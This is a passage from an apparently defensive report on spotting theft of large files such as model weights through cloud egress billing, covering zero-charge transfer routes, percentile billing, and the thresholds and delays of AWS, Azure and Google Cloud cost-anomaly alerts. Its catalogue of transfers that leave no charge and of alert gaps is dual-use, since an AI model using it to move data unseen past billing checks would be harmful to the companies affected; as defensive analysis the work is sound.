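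### Why gigabytes are a better signal than dollars

A theft of a given size always moves the same number of gigabytes, but its cost depends on prices, discounts and other traffic that month. For 5,000 billed units, the range is wide:

| Circumstances | Added charge |
|---|---|
| AWS, nothing else sent that month | $441 |
| AWS, after the company has already sent 60 TB | $350 |
| AWS, within a research customer's egress waiver | $0 |
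| Azure, from South America over Microsoft's network, nothing else sent | $887 |
| Google Cloud Standard Tier, nothing else sent | $408 |
| Google Cloud Premium Tier, to mainland China, nothing else sent | $1,110 |

The second row follows from how AWS pools traffic. *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* lists more than a dozen services whose egress counts towards the same tiers. A theft therefore adds C(B + V) − C(B) to the bill, where C is the charge for a given volume, B is the amount the company would have sent anyway and V is the amount stolen. If the company already sends a lot of data, V falls into the cheaper tiers, so the theft tends to add less to the bill than it would if normal traffic were light.

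AWS waives egress fees for qualifying researchers and academic customers, up to 15 per cent of their total monthly spending. For a laboratory that spends $50,000 a month, the waiver covers up to $7,500, enough for about 95,000 gigabytes at the listed rates. A thief could therefore take 20 terabytes without changing the amount due, although the billed quantity should still rise by about 20,000 gigabytes. Microsoft also waives internet egress charges for eligible academic customers, provided those charges stay below 15 per cent of the monthly bill.

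AWS and Microsoft both offer free egress to customers who are moving their data elsewhere, and AWS offers reduced rates to some customers in the European Union and the United Kingdom. During a move, a large transfer is weaker evidence of theft, because many terabytes leave legitimately. A company can still compare the amount that left with the amount it meant to move. If it meant to move 80 terabytes and the provider billed for 95, it should find out whether repeated downloads account for the other 15.

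Cost can also change when the traffic hasn't. Google Cloud raised some of its egress prices in February 2024, but customers on fixed contracts kept their old prices until renewal, according to Google Cloud's *Virtual Private Cloud pricing*. Exchange rates can have a similar effect outside the United States, because Microsoft sets its prices in dollars and converts them at a rate it updates every month. Anyone monitoring only the cost in euros would need to rule out a currency change before treating a rise as a sign of theft.

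Dollar figures still let a company compare a jump in egress with a jump in rented servers. They are also a good way to spot stolen computing, which can produce far larger bills than stolen data, and they determine whether many automatic alerts go off. But to tell whether a large file has left, a company should set its baseline in gigabytes, with a separate one for each account and usage type where it can.

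A company can also check whether an unexplained rise in egress, measured in gigabytes, is close to the size of one of its most valuable files or a multiple of it. On Google Cloud, one copy of the 2.1-terabyte model would add about 1,956 gibibytes, plus a little for network overhead. A match wouldn't prove what left, since other transfers can happen to be the same size, but investigators could use it to decide which access logs to read first. Compression would reduce the amount transferred, so a rise smaller than the original file doesn't rule out a complete copy.

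## Transfers that leave no charge on the victim's bill

Tracking gigabytes instead of dollars helps only if the provider lists the gigabytes on the victim's account. Suppose the thief copies the 500-gigabyte archive from the company's bucket in Ohio to a server that another AWS customer runs in the same region. AWS charges nothing for this transfer, even though the data goes to a different customer. Strictly speaking, the transfer isn't egress, because the data never leaves the region.

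A theft may add no charge to the victim's bill for any of four reasons. The provider may meter the bytes but price them at zero, leave the transfer off the bill entirely, or charge another party. Or the victim may pay a fixed fee for a line, regardless of traffic. The table lists the main cases and the record a defender would need for each.

| Transfer | Why there is no charge | Does the data's owner see a quantity? | Record that captures it |
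|---|---|---|---|
| Stored file to another account in the same AWS region | Priced at zero | Yes, by bucket and hour | Object-level log or server access log |
| Stored file to CloudFront, the AWS content-delivery network | Priced at zero | Yes, by bucket and hour | Server access log |
| Stored file to a free destination inside Azure | Priced at zero | Yes, in storage metrics | Storage metrics for volume, storage logs for the reader |
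| Google Cloud traffic in its free multicloud scheme | Priced at zero | Yes, as a separate row | Flow log |
| Server to another customer's bucket, through a free private route to storage | Not itemised | Probably not | Flow log |
| Server to server within one zone or private network | Not itemised | Often not | Flow log |
| Sharing of a snapshot (a saved copy of a disk) | Not itemised | No | Permission-change log |
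| Download from requester-pays storage, where the reader pays | Billed to another party | Probably not | Server access log or object-level log |
| Data read over a private link from a service the company publishes | Billed to another party | Only load-balancer usage, if any | Flow log and the link's traffic metrics |
| Data sent over a dedicated line with a flat monthly fee | Flat fee | Depends on the provider | Byte counters on the company's router |
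| Data sent over an internet line with percentile billing | Extra traffic may not affect the fee | A speed, not a volume | The carrier's counters and the company's own |

Defenders can test the third column by copying a file of known size between two of their own accounts, waiting a day for the usage data, and checking which rows have grown.

### Metered but priced at zero

AWS meters its zero-priced S3 usage types by the hour, so the stolen archive should add about 500 gigabytes to one of them. The usage type's code doesn't identify the receiving account, so the row looks the same whether the archive went to the company's own server or a stranger's.

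The volume of free traffic can also hide a theft. AWS's *Understand Amazon S3 data transfer costs by classifying requests with Amazon Athena* notes that free transfers may make up most of a customer's S3 usage. If the company's own servers read 20,000 gigabytes a day from the bucket, the theft adds only 2.5 per cent to that day's total, whereas it would cause a fivefold jump in the bucket's internet traffic.

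That guide also gives a method for tracing transfer costs through the server access logs, but the method would miss this theft because it discards every request that cost nothing, including requests from private addresses, from AWS's public addresses in the same region, and from CloudFront. An investigator should look at the requests it discards. The address alone may not show who made a request, since a public AWS address in Ohio could belong to the company or to any other customer there. But the logs also record the requester unless the request is anonymous, and an unfamiliar requester who read 500 gigabytes would be a very good lead.

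A theft through CloudFront can be split across two customers' bills. AWS charges nothing to send cacheable data from its other services to CloudFront, but it charges for what CloudFront then sends to users, according to AWS's *Amazon CloudFront pay-as-you-go pricing*. If the victim runs the CloudFront service involved, both steps should appear in its usage data, though the second may also cost nothing because the first terabyte a month is free. If another customer runs it, that customer pays for the second step and the victim sees only the free transfer to CloudFront. A company that doesn't use CloudFront should have no such transfers in its usage data, so even a small quantity is worth investigating.

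Some transfers with no network charge still produce other charges. Google Cloud doesn't charge for moving data between buckets in the same location, but it does charge a retrieval fee for reading files in its colder storage classes. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists the fee as $0.01, $0.02 or $0.05 per gibibyte, depending on the class. Copying the 2.1-terabyte model out of the coldest class would add about $98 to the bill. There is no retrieval fee for standard storage, or when the customer lets Google Cloud choose the storage class automatically.

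Operation counts are less useful here than for S3 downloads, because Google Cloud can bill copying a file as one operation regardless of the file's size or how many requests the copy takes. A defender should look instead at the bucket's data access logs, which Google Cloud customers generally have to enable.

Google Cloud does not count a single region and a multi-region as the "same location", even when the region lies inside the multi-region. Copying data from a bucket in its US multi-region to a bucket in Iowa therefore costs $0.02 per gibibyte, which would appear on the company's bill.

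Azure makes the gap easier to measure. The egress metric for Azure storage covers data sent to outside clients and data sent within Azure, so Microsoft warns that it doesn't reflect billable egress. For a defender that is an advantage, because the metric includes traffic that the bill omits. A newer reporting tool, Azure Storage Discovery, puts the two figures side by side for each storage account:

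unpriced egress = total egress − billable egress

If an account normally sends 100 gigabytes of unpriced egress in a period and the figure rises to 600, something inside Azure has received an extra 500 gigabytes. The tool doesn't show the recipient, because Microsoft breaks down only billable egress by destination, so an investigator would need storage logs to learn who read the data. Microsoft offers these reports only on the paid Standard plan.

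Google Cloud's Data Transfer Essentials service lets companies in the European Union and the United Kingdom that run the same work on several clouds send qualifying traffic to another provider free of charge. Google Cloud meters this traffic separately and lists it on the bill at zero charge, so defenders can still monitor how much data leaves under this category.

A customer must opt in and specify the outside addresses, and the service covers only traffic within one organisation. According to its *Data Transfer Essentials overview*, Google Cloud may check that a destination qualifies, and it bills traffic to an invalid one as ordinary internet egress. These restrictions protect Google Cloud's revenue, so a defender shouldn't count on them to catch a thief. It would be sensible to review any new address, since an administrator should be able to explain why it was added.

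### Movements that the bill doesn't list

On AWS, the owner of a snapshot can share it with another account, which can then create its own disk from it. The owner's bill has no row for data sent, because the only change on the owner's side is to a permission.

The logs cover snapshot sharing better than they cover most downloads. CloudTrail records the creation, copying and sharing of snapshots as management events, which appear in its 90-day history without any setup, unlike downloads from S3. AWS (2021) added optional data events for reads of individual blocks of a snapshot. According to AWS, CloudTrail also records when another account copies a shared snapshot or creates a disk from it. With these events, an investigator can tell whether another account took the data or was only given access to it.

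To share an encrypted snapshot, the customer has to share its key too, which gives defenders a second permission change to look for. The key must be one the customer manages, because AWS doesn't allow customers to share snapshots encrypted with its default key. Customers can share a snapshot publicly only if it is unencrypted, and they can block public sharing across a whole region. A company that has no reason to share disks with outsiders could treat every such permission change as an incident until someone explains it. This would produce far fewer false alarms than an alert on transfer volume.

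A company's server can also send data to storage that somebody else owns without adding a charge to the company's bill. AWS charges nothing for direct transfers between its virtual servers and S3 in the same region, and many companies keep this traffic off the internet with a free storage endpoint, a private route from their network to S3. S3 has a usage type for data that arrives from servers in the region, but because this is S3 usage, AWS probably attributes it to the owner of the receiving bucket. The company that owns the server would then see no quantity, even in a search that includes rows with a cost of zero.

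The flow log still records these transfers because it counts bytes at the server's own network connection. It can show that a database server sent 500 gigabytes to S3 in an hour, but not which bucket received them. If that server normally sends S3 only a 10-gigabyte backup each night, the extra traffic would stand out. The company can then check whether its own buckets received the data. If they didn't, the data probably went to someone else's bucket.

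Besides the NAT gateway, AWS bills for data that passes through a transit gateway (which joins several private networks) or a paid private link, and these charges can also reveal the traffic. The same 500 gigabytes might therefore appear on one company's bill but not another's, depending on how each has arranged its network. Defenders need to know which of these services their traffic passes through before they interpret a missing charge.

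Microsoft doesn't charge for traffic between servers on the same virtual network or between availability zones. It used to charge $0.01 a gigabyte for traffic between zones, as Data Center Dynamics reported when Microsoft dropped the fee. Microsoft's price list has a meter for cross-zone traffic, so a customer's cost data may still show the quantity transferred. A defender should check this before relying on it, and a separate record such as a flow log is safer.

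Peering, which joins two private networks, usually leaves better evidence. Azure charges for peering traffic in both directions. According to AWS, when peering traffic crosses regions, the bill can show a usage type that includes only one region instead of the usual two. A rule that flags transfers to unfamiliar regions could miss that row because the usage type doesn't include the destination. Investigators can find the destination in the flow log and the record of who created the peering connection.

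On Google Cloud, traffic between servers in the same zone and the same private network is free if it uses internal addresses. Traffic between different private networks over external addresses costs the same as internet egress, even within a zone. A transfer to a stranger's server is therefore more visible on the bill than the equivalent transfer out of S3.

Unusually, Google Cloud doesn't charge for data that a virtual server sends to Google Drive, Gmail or YouTube. A Drive account can belong to anyone, so data can leave the company's control without a transfer charge. Flow logs can still record which server sent the data and how much, but they don't identify the owner of the receiving account. To find the owner, an investigator would need records from the server itself or from Google.

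### Charges that go to another party

The owner of an S3 bucket normally pays when someone downloads from it. With requester-pays storage, the downloader pays for the request and the transfer, and the owner pays only for storage. Organisations use this to share large public datasets, such as maps and collections of web pages, without paying for each download.

Requester Pays removes the charge from the bucket owner's bill only if the reader uses another account. AWS's *Using Requester Pays general purpose buckets for storage transfers and usage* explains that when a requester takes on a role, which is a set of permissions belonging to an account, the account that owns the role pays. A thief who uses the company's own stolen role would leave the charge on the company's bill. Another account can be charged only if it has permission to read the bucket, and the permission-change log should record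 when someone granted that permission.

AWS also requires everyone who downloads from such a bucket to identify themselves, because it needs to know whom to charge. This gives an investigator an account that AWS bills, which an internet download often doesn't, though the account may also be stolen. If the downloader first asks AWS to restore a file from cold storage, the owner still pays the retrieval charge, so the owner's bill may hold part of the evidence.

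Private links divide charges similarly. A private link lets a customer reach a service in another company's cloud network without crossing the public internet. On Google Cloud, the customer who uses the service pays an hourly fee plus $0.01 a gibibyte for traffic in both directions, up to a very high volume. The company that publishes the service pays nothing for the data, but it does pay for any load balancer, which distributes requests among its servers.

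AWS charges the party that owns the connection to a published service for traffic in both directions. If an outsider reads the 500-gigabyte archive through a service the company publishes, the outsider therefore pays the data charge of about $5. If a server inside the company instead sends the archive to a service that someone else publishes, the company is the customer and the $5 appears on its own bill. A company that publishes services should keep its own traffic metrics for them, because its bill may barely change however much data users take.

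In all of these cases, the provider also has the receiving account's records, since both accounts are its customers. It could in principle match a 500-gigabyte transfer listed at no charge on the victim's account with the account that received the data. But it also owes the other customer some confidentiality, so a victim may need the police or a court order to get that information. Asking early is worthwhile because the provider's detailed logs expire.

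### Dedicated lines and flat fees

Large companies often rent a private line between their own site and a cloud provider. Some providers charge by the gigabyte for data on these lines, while others charge a fixed monthly fee. *What Is Data Egress?* (Bogusch, 2024) lists Oracle's price for a 10-gigabit-per-second line as $918 a month with unlimited egress. At full speed, that line could carry the 2.1-terabyte model in 28 minutes without adding to the bill.

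Bogusch, who works for Oracle, compares it with AWS as a sales argument. At half the line's capacity, a month's traffic is 1,620 terabytes, and he estimates that AWS would charge $34,020 to carry it over its own private line. That is about two cents a gigabyte, so a 5-terabyte transfer would add roughly $100 to an AWS bill. Oracle's cheaper contract therefore gives a defender less information. The AWS codes for these private connections end in "DataXfer-Out:dc.3", so a search for codes that end in "DataXfer-Out" would miss them.

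A dedicated line normally leads to the company's own building or to space it rents in a data centre, so data that crosses the line has not yet left the company's control. The router at that end counts every byte that arrives. If it receives 5 terabytes that no backup or scheduled job explains, the company may still have time to find the data before it goes further.

### How percentile billing ignores the busiest hours

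The last step out of a company's own data centre is usually an internet line, and carriers often price these lines by speed instead of volume. A common method is 95th-percentile billing. The carrier measures the average speed over every five-minute interval, which gives 8,640 readings in a 30-day month. It sorts the readings from highest to lowest, ignores the top 5 per cent, and charges for the highest one that remains. If r₁ is the highest reading, r₂ the next and so on, then:

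billed speed = r₄₃₃

The carrier has ignored 432 readings, or 36 hours. Companies like the method because an occasional busy evening doesn't raise the price, but a large theft may also leave the invoice unchanged.

Suppose the company's line can carry 10 gigabits a second and normally runs at a steady 2. A thief sends out 5 terabytes using the remaining 8 gigabits a second. The transfer takes about 83 minutes and fills 17 of the five-minute intervals. All 17 readings fall within the 432 that the carrier ignores, so the company still pays for 2 gigabits a second.

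The result differs slightly if the company already has many busy hours, perhaps because it runs large backups every night. The 17 new readings then push 17 ordinary peaks out of the ignored group, and the billed speed changes from the old r₄₃₃ to the old r₄₁₆. Those two readings would be close together in a typical month, so the price might rise a little, but probably nobody would connect the increase with a theft.

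The carrier's readings are much better evidence than the invoice. A graph of them would show traffic jumping from 2 gigabits a second to 10 and staying there for well over an hour. The company's own router can supply similar counters, along with flow records that add the addresses at each end. Since the carrier takes its readings on its own equipment, an intruder who has altered the company's router records may not be able to alter the carrier's.

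Defenders should keep the five-minute readings, because monitoring software often saves space by averaging old data over longer periods. The 83-minute burst would raise the average speed for the whole day from 2 gigabits a second to only about 2.46, which could pass for a busy day. Carriers have different contracts and keep readings for different lengths of time, so a company should ask its carrier, before any investigation, how long the readings will be available.

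### Providers and contracts that remove the charge

Some storage providers don't charge for egress. Filebase's *Free Egress* advertises storage at $15 a terabyte with free downloads, and charges for requests beyond the allowance in the customer's plan. A customer who kept the 2.1-terabyte model there would pay about $32 a month for storage, and an extra download wouldn't change that charge. The provider may still count the bytes, since it has to manage its network, but customers with no transfer charge to dispute may never ask to see the count. A company choosing such a provider should find out whether it offers usage figures and access logs, and how long it keeps them.

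Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft waive egress fees for departing customers. Google was first, in January 2024, according to Computer Weekly. AWS's waiver covers customers who move everything off AWS or off one AWS service. AWS also waives the transfer charge between regions for eligible customers who move data from Singapore to its Malaysia or Thailand region.

These waivers are a fairly small gap, because the customer has to ask for them, and the request is also a useful record. Microsoft gives departing customers a credit, which suggests that the original usage would still appear on the account alongside the credit. If an account has a waiver that nobody at the company remembers requesting, the company should treat it as suspicious and ask the provider who applied for it.

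European law will soon make free transfers more common. Under Article 29 of the EU's Data Act, cloud providers may charge customers only reduced fees for switching to a competitor until 12 January 2027 and nothing from that date, according to DATUREX's *Gradual withdrawal of switching charges*.

The European Commission has since proposed changes to the Act in its Digital Omnibus package, and Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) described the cloud-switching rules as a contested part of the negotiations in June 2026. The proposal would exempt some custom-made services under older contracts from the switching rules, but Taylor Wessing notes that the exemption doesn't extend to Article 29. In July 2026, Greenberg Traurig still expected the ban to take full effect on 12 January 2027, but thought it unclear which switching-related charges providers could keep.

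The ban applies only to switching, so a provider could still charge the company as usual if a thief downloaded the archive to a home computer. Under a separate rule in the Act, providers may charge at cost for transfers by customers who use several clouds at once. Channels TV, citing Reuters, reported in 2025 that Microsoft had introduced at-cost fees in the EU. Google's free service for this traffic went further than the rule required.

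Before a European company switches cloud providers, it should ask its current provider whether the bill will still list the gigabytes transferred when the charge for them is zero. If it won't, the company will need storage metrics or access logs to check how much data left.

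## How cost-anomaly alerts work and what tests show

Data theft can add a charge to a cloud bill, but few companies check their line items every day. Cost-anomaly alerts reduce the need for daily checks, but providers built them to protect budgets. Before relying on these alerts to reveal a theft, a company needs to know how large the theft must be to trigger one and how long the alert takes to arrive.

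### From usage to a warning on AWS

AWS Cost Anomaly Detection takes its data from Cost Explorer, where a charge can take up to 24 hours to appear. AWS runs the detector about three times a day, after processing new billing data. The detector uses net unblended cost, which is the cost after discounts. If a discount or waiver reduces a transfer charge to zero, the detector probably will not flag the transfer.

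The customer first creates a monitor, which can track spending by service, by member account, or by labels the customer has assigned to costs. A machine-learning model then forecasts spending from past spending. According to AWS's *Getting Started*, the detector adjusts daily for growth and for regular patterns, such as higher spending at the start of a month. It needs at least ten days of history, so it can't flag spending on a service the company has only just begun to use. A simple rule that reports any service the first time it appears on the bill would cover this gap.

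In November 2025, AWS switched the detector from comparing calendar days to comparing rolling 24-hour windows (AWS, 2025). Under the old method, a run in the middle of a day compared an incomplete total with complete ones. Now a run at noon on Tuesday compares spending since noon on Monday with spending in earlier noon-to-noon periods.

Suppose S3 usually costs the company $100 a day, spread evenly, and the theft of the 500-gigabyte archive adds $45 at ten in the morning. If the cost data were up to date at noon, the old method would compare $95 with a normal full day of $100 and find nothing unusual. The new one would compare $145 with $100.

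For each anomaly, the detector calculates two figures:

impact = actual spend − expected spend

impact percentage = impact ÷ expected spend × 100

In a sample message published by AWS, the expected spend is $300 and the actual spend is $1,301. The impact is $1,001, or 333.67 per cent.

The detector then estimates what caused the increase. It ranks combinations of service, account, region and usage type by their effect on cost and shows up to ten of them (AWS, 2024). For a theft, the most useful entry would pair the usage type for internet egress with the account that sent the data. But a $450 transfer may not make the list if it happens during a much larger anomaly. An investigator can still find it by sorting that day's usage types by gigabytes in the cost console.

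The last step is the notification threshold, which doesn't affect detection. AWS lists anomalies below the threshold in the console but doesn't send a message about them. Customers who want a message as soon as the detector flags an anomaly must use Amazon SNS, the AWS notification service, because direct email subscriptions offer only a daily or weekly summary.

### The settings a new customer gets

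Since 27 March 2023, AWS has set up the detector automatically for new Cost Explorer customers with a payer account or a standalone account. They get a monitor that tracks each service separately and a daily email to the account's root address, which belongs to its original login. The email lists the ten anomalies with the largest cost impact, and includes an anomaly only if spend exceeds the expected amount by more than 40 per cent and by more than $100. Customers who already used Cost Explorer on that date have to set up the detector themselves.

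These defaults suit a finance team but not catching a theft. At $45, the stolen archive is below the $100 minimum, so a company with the default settings would get no email, even if the detector listed the theft in the console. A 5-terabyte copy at $450 is above the minimum, but it passes the percentage test only if the company expected to spend less than $1,125 on that service that day (450 ÷ 0.40 = 1,125). Many small companies spend less than that on S3 each day, but a large AI developer probably spends far more.

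A security team could instead set a fixed threshold just below the cost of copying out its most valuable file, with no percentage condition. For the archive, that would be about $40. The team would get more false alarms, but it can limit them by setting a different threshold for each service, which AWS (2025) has allowed since May 2025. AWS suggests higher thresholds for machine-learning services, whose costs jump during training. An AI developer could follow that advice and still keep a low threshold for the storage service that holds its model weights.

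The choice of monitor also matters. A monitor that follows a whole member account adds up all its services, so a fall in one can offset a rise in another. If a training run ends on the day of a theft, the account's total may even fall. A service monitor avoids this but still combines S3's transfer charges with its storage and request charges. Labelling the bucket that holds the archive and monitoring that label would narrow the total to that bucket's charges.

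A standalone company's monitor also stops working if the company joins a larger organisation and its payer account becomes a member account. Someone must then recreate the monitor. The detector does not cover products sold through AWS Marketplace, including Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. An intruder could therefore run those models at the company's expense without setting off an anomaly alert. AWS tells customers to track these charges with a budget alert, which sends a message when spending reaches a set amount.

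### How Azure and Google Cloud differ

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Machine-learning forecast | WaveNet, a neural network | Machine-learning forecast |
| History needed | 10 days | Trains on 60 days | No minimum in the current guide |
| Total it tests | Each service, account or labelled group | Each subscription | Each project |
| Delay | Up to 24 hours, plus any wait for a summary email | 36 hours after the day ends | Next day |
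| Message by default | Daily email for new customers | None until the customer creates a rule | Email to billing administrators for each anomaly |

Azure's detector is the slowest and least detailed of the three. According to Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost*, it forecasts a single daily total for each subscription, Azure's unit for grouping resources and their costs, and checks whether the actual total falls outside the expected range. It runs 36 hours after the day ends in UTC, so if a theft takes place just after midnight on Monday, the detector won't evaluate that day's costs until noon on Wednesday.

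Azure sends only one email per anomaly, whereas AWS keeps sending notices while an anomaly remains above the threshold. Before sending the email, Azure also checks the permissions of the person who created the alert rule. If that person has left the company and lost access, the emails stop. Assigning the rule to a service principal, an identity that belongs to a program, prevents this.

Google Cloud has changed its requirements for anomaly detection several times. It says the 2024 preview needed 30 days of history and $100 of spending over six months. By September 2025, it required six months of history. The current guide, *View and manage cost anomalies*, gives no minimum, so a company with a new project should test whether the detector covers it.

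The full release in October 2025 added thresholds that Google Cloud sets automatically and updates daily, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing release notes*. Customers can choose their own thresholds, but notification settings apply to every project on the billing account. A company therefore can't turn off notifications for a training project that triggers many alerts without also turning them off for the project where it keeps its archive, which triggers few. Unlike AWS, Google Cloud calculates costs before subtracting promotional credits, so a credit wouldn't hide a transfer charge from the detector.

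None of the three providers offers a ready-made monitor for egress alone. DoiT's detector comes closer because it tests each SKU, or priced item, as well as each service. Egress has its own SKUs, so the detector could flag a jump in transfer cost even if it were small next to the cost of storage. It needs 14 days of billing data to establish a baseline.

### The model Palo Alto Networks built

Some large companies build their own detectors. Patel and Sharma (2024), in *Palo Alto Networks deploys custom AI-powered cost anomaly detection*, describe one that the security company developed with Google Cloud's consultants. Palo Alto Networks had found Google Cloud's standard detector useful, but its applications span many projects and it wanted to group costs by application. It also wanted the same kind of alert across all its clouds.

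The team chose ARIMA+, a version of a standard statistical method that forecasts a series from its past values and past forecast errors. They trained it on 13 months of net spending for specific applications and gave it a calendar of known spikes. The model produces upper and lower bounds for expected spending. When spending exceeds the upper bound, the system calculates the increase in dollars and as a percentage, groups similar anomalies, and sends a Slack message to the team that runs the application.

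With 13 months of data, the model can account for yearly patterns that a 60-day history would miss. Grouping by application brings the alert to people who should know whether a large transfer was planned. Patel and Sharma note that an anomaly can indicate anything from a simple misconfiguration to a security breach.

Patel and Sharma describe only one case in detail, a misconfiguration that led a customer's system to process far more data than usual. They don't report how many anomalies the model found or missed, or how many alerts were false. Patel works for Palo Alto Networks and Sharma for Google Cloud, so both had reason to present the project well. Their article describes the design well, but it doesn't show that the design would detect a theft.

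### Two hands-on tests

Staff at Classmethod, a Japanese cloud services company, have published two tests of the AWS detector. In the first, *What AWS Cost Anomaly Detection is good at*, Kodaka (2026) set a notification threshold of $20 and asked for daily summaries. A private network connection in the Tokyo region then began adding $4 to $5 a day to the bill.

| Date in March 2026 | What happened |
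|---|---|
| 9 | The extra cost began |
| 9 to 15 | The detector listed the anomaly in the console, but AWS sent no notice |
| 16 | The first notice arrived, with a total of $28.99, and Kodaka deleted the connection |
| 17 to 20 | Notices continued every day, and the total had reached $43.70 by 19 March |
| 21 | The notices had stopped |

The notice arrived seven days after the cost began, mainly because of the $20 threshold. At $4 to $5 a day, the total would have passed it on about the fifth day. Delayed cost data and the wait for a daily summary presumably account for most of the remaining time. Anyone who opened the console that week could have seen the anomaly.

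A theft in a single day, however, would exceed a $20 threshold at once, because the stolen archive would add $45. The test is more relevant to a slow leak that adds a few dollars a day. Kodaka warns that the detector may miss costs that rise gradually and may come to treat a continuing cost as normal. AWS says its model detects continuous increases as well as sudden ones. The test doesn't show which is right, because the cost rose once and then stayed level. Comparing total gigabytes from month to month would detect slow leaks either way.

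The notice listed the service, account, region and usage type, but not the connection responsible. An investigator would have to find that in the billing export or the logs.

The second test, Classmethod's *I tried testing the improvement of AWS Cost Anomaly Detection's "faster detection"* (2025), looked at timing. The tester examined records from three accounts after AWS introduced rolling windows, but the records gave only the date of each anomaly, so they couldn't show whether detection was faster. The tester then plotted the arrival times of 91 notices sent to one account between 1 October and 24 November 2025.

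Before 14 November, the notices tended to arrive in clusters. After that date they were more spread out, with some arriving at 09:00 and 02:00 UTC. Classmethod concluded that AWS had introduced the change gradually, starting about a week before the announcement, and that detection had become faster.

The evidence for faster detection is weak. Calculating an alert's delay requires knowing when the spending occurred, and nobody recorded that. The later period also lasted only 11 days, compared with 44 for the earlier one. The pattern fits AWS's description of the change but doesn't show how much time it saves.

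Neither test involved data transfer or created a cost of known size at a known time. They cover a few accounts at one company and can't show how often the detector misses a real anomaly. The guides from AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud don't give detection or false-alarm rates.

A company can run a more useful test itself by copying a 500-gigabyte dummy file to a computer outside AWS and recording how long a notice takes to arrive and who reads it. The test would cost about $45 at list price, so the alert threshold would have to be lower than that.

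### When $450 stands out

Whether a detector flags a theft depends largely on how much the company's costs vary from day to day. Statisticians measure this with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a day's cost and the average. Dividing the cost of the theft by the standard deviation shows how far the theft stands out:

z = cost of the theft ÷ standard deviation of daily cost

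The table compares two accounts. A common rule of thumb flags a day whose cost is more than three standard deviations above the average.

| | Busy account | Quiet account |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of daily transfer cost | $2,000 | $5 |
| z for a 5-terabyte copy, at $450 | 0.2 | 90 |
| z for the 500-gigabyte archive, at $45 | 0.02 | 9 |
| Rise above the average that the rule would flag | $6,000 | $15 |

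In the busy account, the 5-terabyte copy would be almost impossible to notice. If daily costs follow a bell curve, about four days in ten are at least 0.2 standard deviations above the average without any theft. The three-deviation rule has about a 0.13 per cent chance of a false alarm on an ordinary day, and the theft raises the chance of an alert that day to only about 0.28 per cent. In the quiet account, copying even the much smaller archive would trigger an alert, which is a good reason to keep valuable files in an account with little other activity.

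A good forecast can improve the result for the busy account by reducing the variation left unpredicted. Suppose most of the $2,000 variation comes from a regular weekly cycle. If the forecast accounts for that cycle and is typically wrong by only $100, the 5-terabyte copy has a z of 4.5 and the rule flags it. If the variation comes from engineers moving data at irregular times, no forecast based on past costs will help much. A list of planned transfers might help, since the company could subtract their costs before looking for anomalies.

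AWS similarly rates a small rise in steady spending as high severity and a large rise in irregular spending as low severity. The notification threshold doesn't depend on severity, so a data theft that adds $45 to a quiet account's bill could be rated high severity and still trigger no email. Security teams should therefore check the console for high-severity anomalies below the notification threshold.

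Forecasts also work better when they allow for the time of day. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on activity logs from ten simulated environments, which contained 39 cases of bulk copying from databases or between them. The paper's recommended detection system found none of them until the researchers added baselines for data volume. It then found 24 with one baseline for the whole day and 29 with a separate baseline for each hour. The new volume rules raised no false alarms.

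Nightly backups explain much of the difference. The whole-day baseline raised ten false alerts, all on backup traffic. It also found only 2 of 14 sudden increases in copying between databases, whereas the hourly baseline found 7. These results come from simulations and logs, not bills, but backups can distort billing data in the same way. AWS's rolling window doesn't solve this, because any 24-hour period includes the nightly backup. A company that receives hourly rows in its billing export can build its own hourly baseline.

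*Facade* (2024), a paper on detecting theft by insiders, argues more broadly that alerts based on volume catch only the most blatant thefts, and only after the fact, while missing someone who takes a single critical document. This objection is strong for a company worried about chip designs or financial plans, which may fit in a few megabytes. It is weaker for model weights, where the most valuable item is also one of the largest, although the point about timing still applies.

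### Why the warning comes after the copy

Five terabytes is 40 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, the copy takes:

40,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

Suppose the copy starts at 10:00 universal time on a Monday and ends at 11:07. If the providers keep to their stated delays and the charge is large enough to trigger an alert, the warnings would arrive roughly as follows:

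| Warning | When it would arrive |
|---|---|
| AWS, individual notice | By about 11:00 on Tuesday |
| AWS, daily email | Just after midnight at the end of Monday or Tuesday |
| Google Cloud, standard alert | During Tuesday |
| Azure | After noon on Wednesday |

Even the earliest of these would probably come hours after the copy had finished. On a slower connection, an alert might still be in time. At 100 megabits a second, the same copy would take more than four and a half days, so a warning on the second day could save more than half the data. But the charge would be spread out at just under $100 a day, so it would stand out less.

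Google Cloud can warn customers much faster about some services. Since July 2026, it has offered early alerts that use estimated costs and arrive 20 to 40 minutes after the usage. These alerts cover only Google Cloud's AI services and two services for running customers' programs, according to Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*. Its new spending caps, which can halt further use of an AI service within minutes of reaching a limit, cover the same services. Neither the alerts nor the caps cover storage or network egress. A similar alert for egress could arrive while the 67-minute copy was still running, after 1.5 to 3 terabytes had left.

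To stop a fast copy, a company needs measurements that don't pass through the billing system, such as live byte counts from its network or storage. It also needs a person or a program ready to cut the connection within minutes.

Even a late alert can limit the damage, because the company can cancel the stolen credentials before the thief returns for more data. The company can also save evidence before it expires, such as the hourly figures in AWS's cost console, which may be gone by the time the monthly invoice arrives.

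### An overrun that ran for a month

The security researcher Troy Hunt found out how long a large transfer can go unnoticed without an alert. His website, Have I Been Pwned, lets anyone check whether their details have appeared in data breaches and download large files of leaked passwords in scrambled form. The files were stored on Azure, but Cloudflare, a content-delivery network, normally kept copies and served nearly all the downloads.

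*How I Got Pwned by My Cloud Costs* (Hunt, 2022) describes how two of these files grew past 15 gigabytes, the largest size Cloudflare would store under Hunt's settings. From 20 December 2021, downloads of the files came from Azure, at 17.3 gigabytes each. The invoice arrived on 10 January, and Hunt looked at it ten days later, after illness in his household. By then the extra traffic had cost more than AU$11,000, or about US$8,000.

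At the AU$0.1205 a gigabyte he quotes, that is roughly 91,000 gigabytes, about 18 times the 5-terabyte copy. His normal egress had never exceeded 50 gigabytes a day, so the increase would have been obvious to anyone who looked. Under Azure's current schedule, an anomaly alert could have reached him on 22 December, about four weeks before he opened the bill, but only as a single email just before Christmas.

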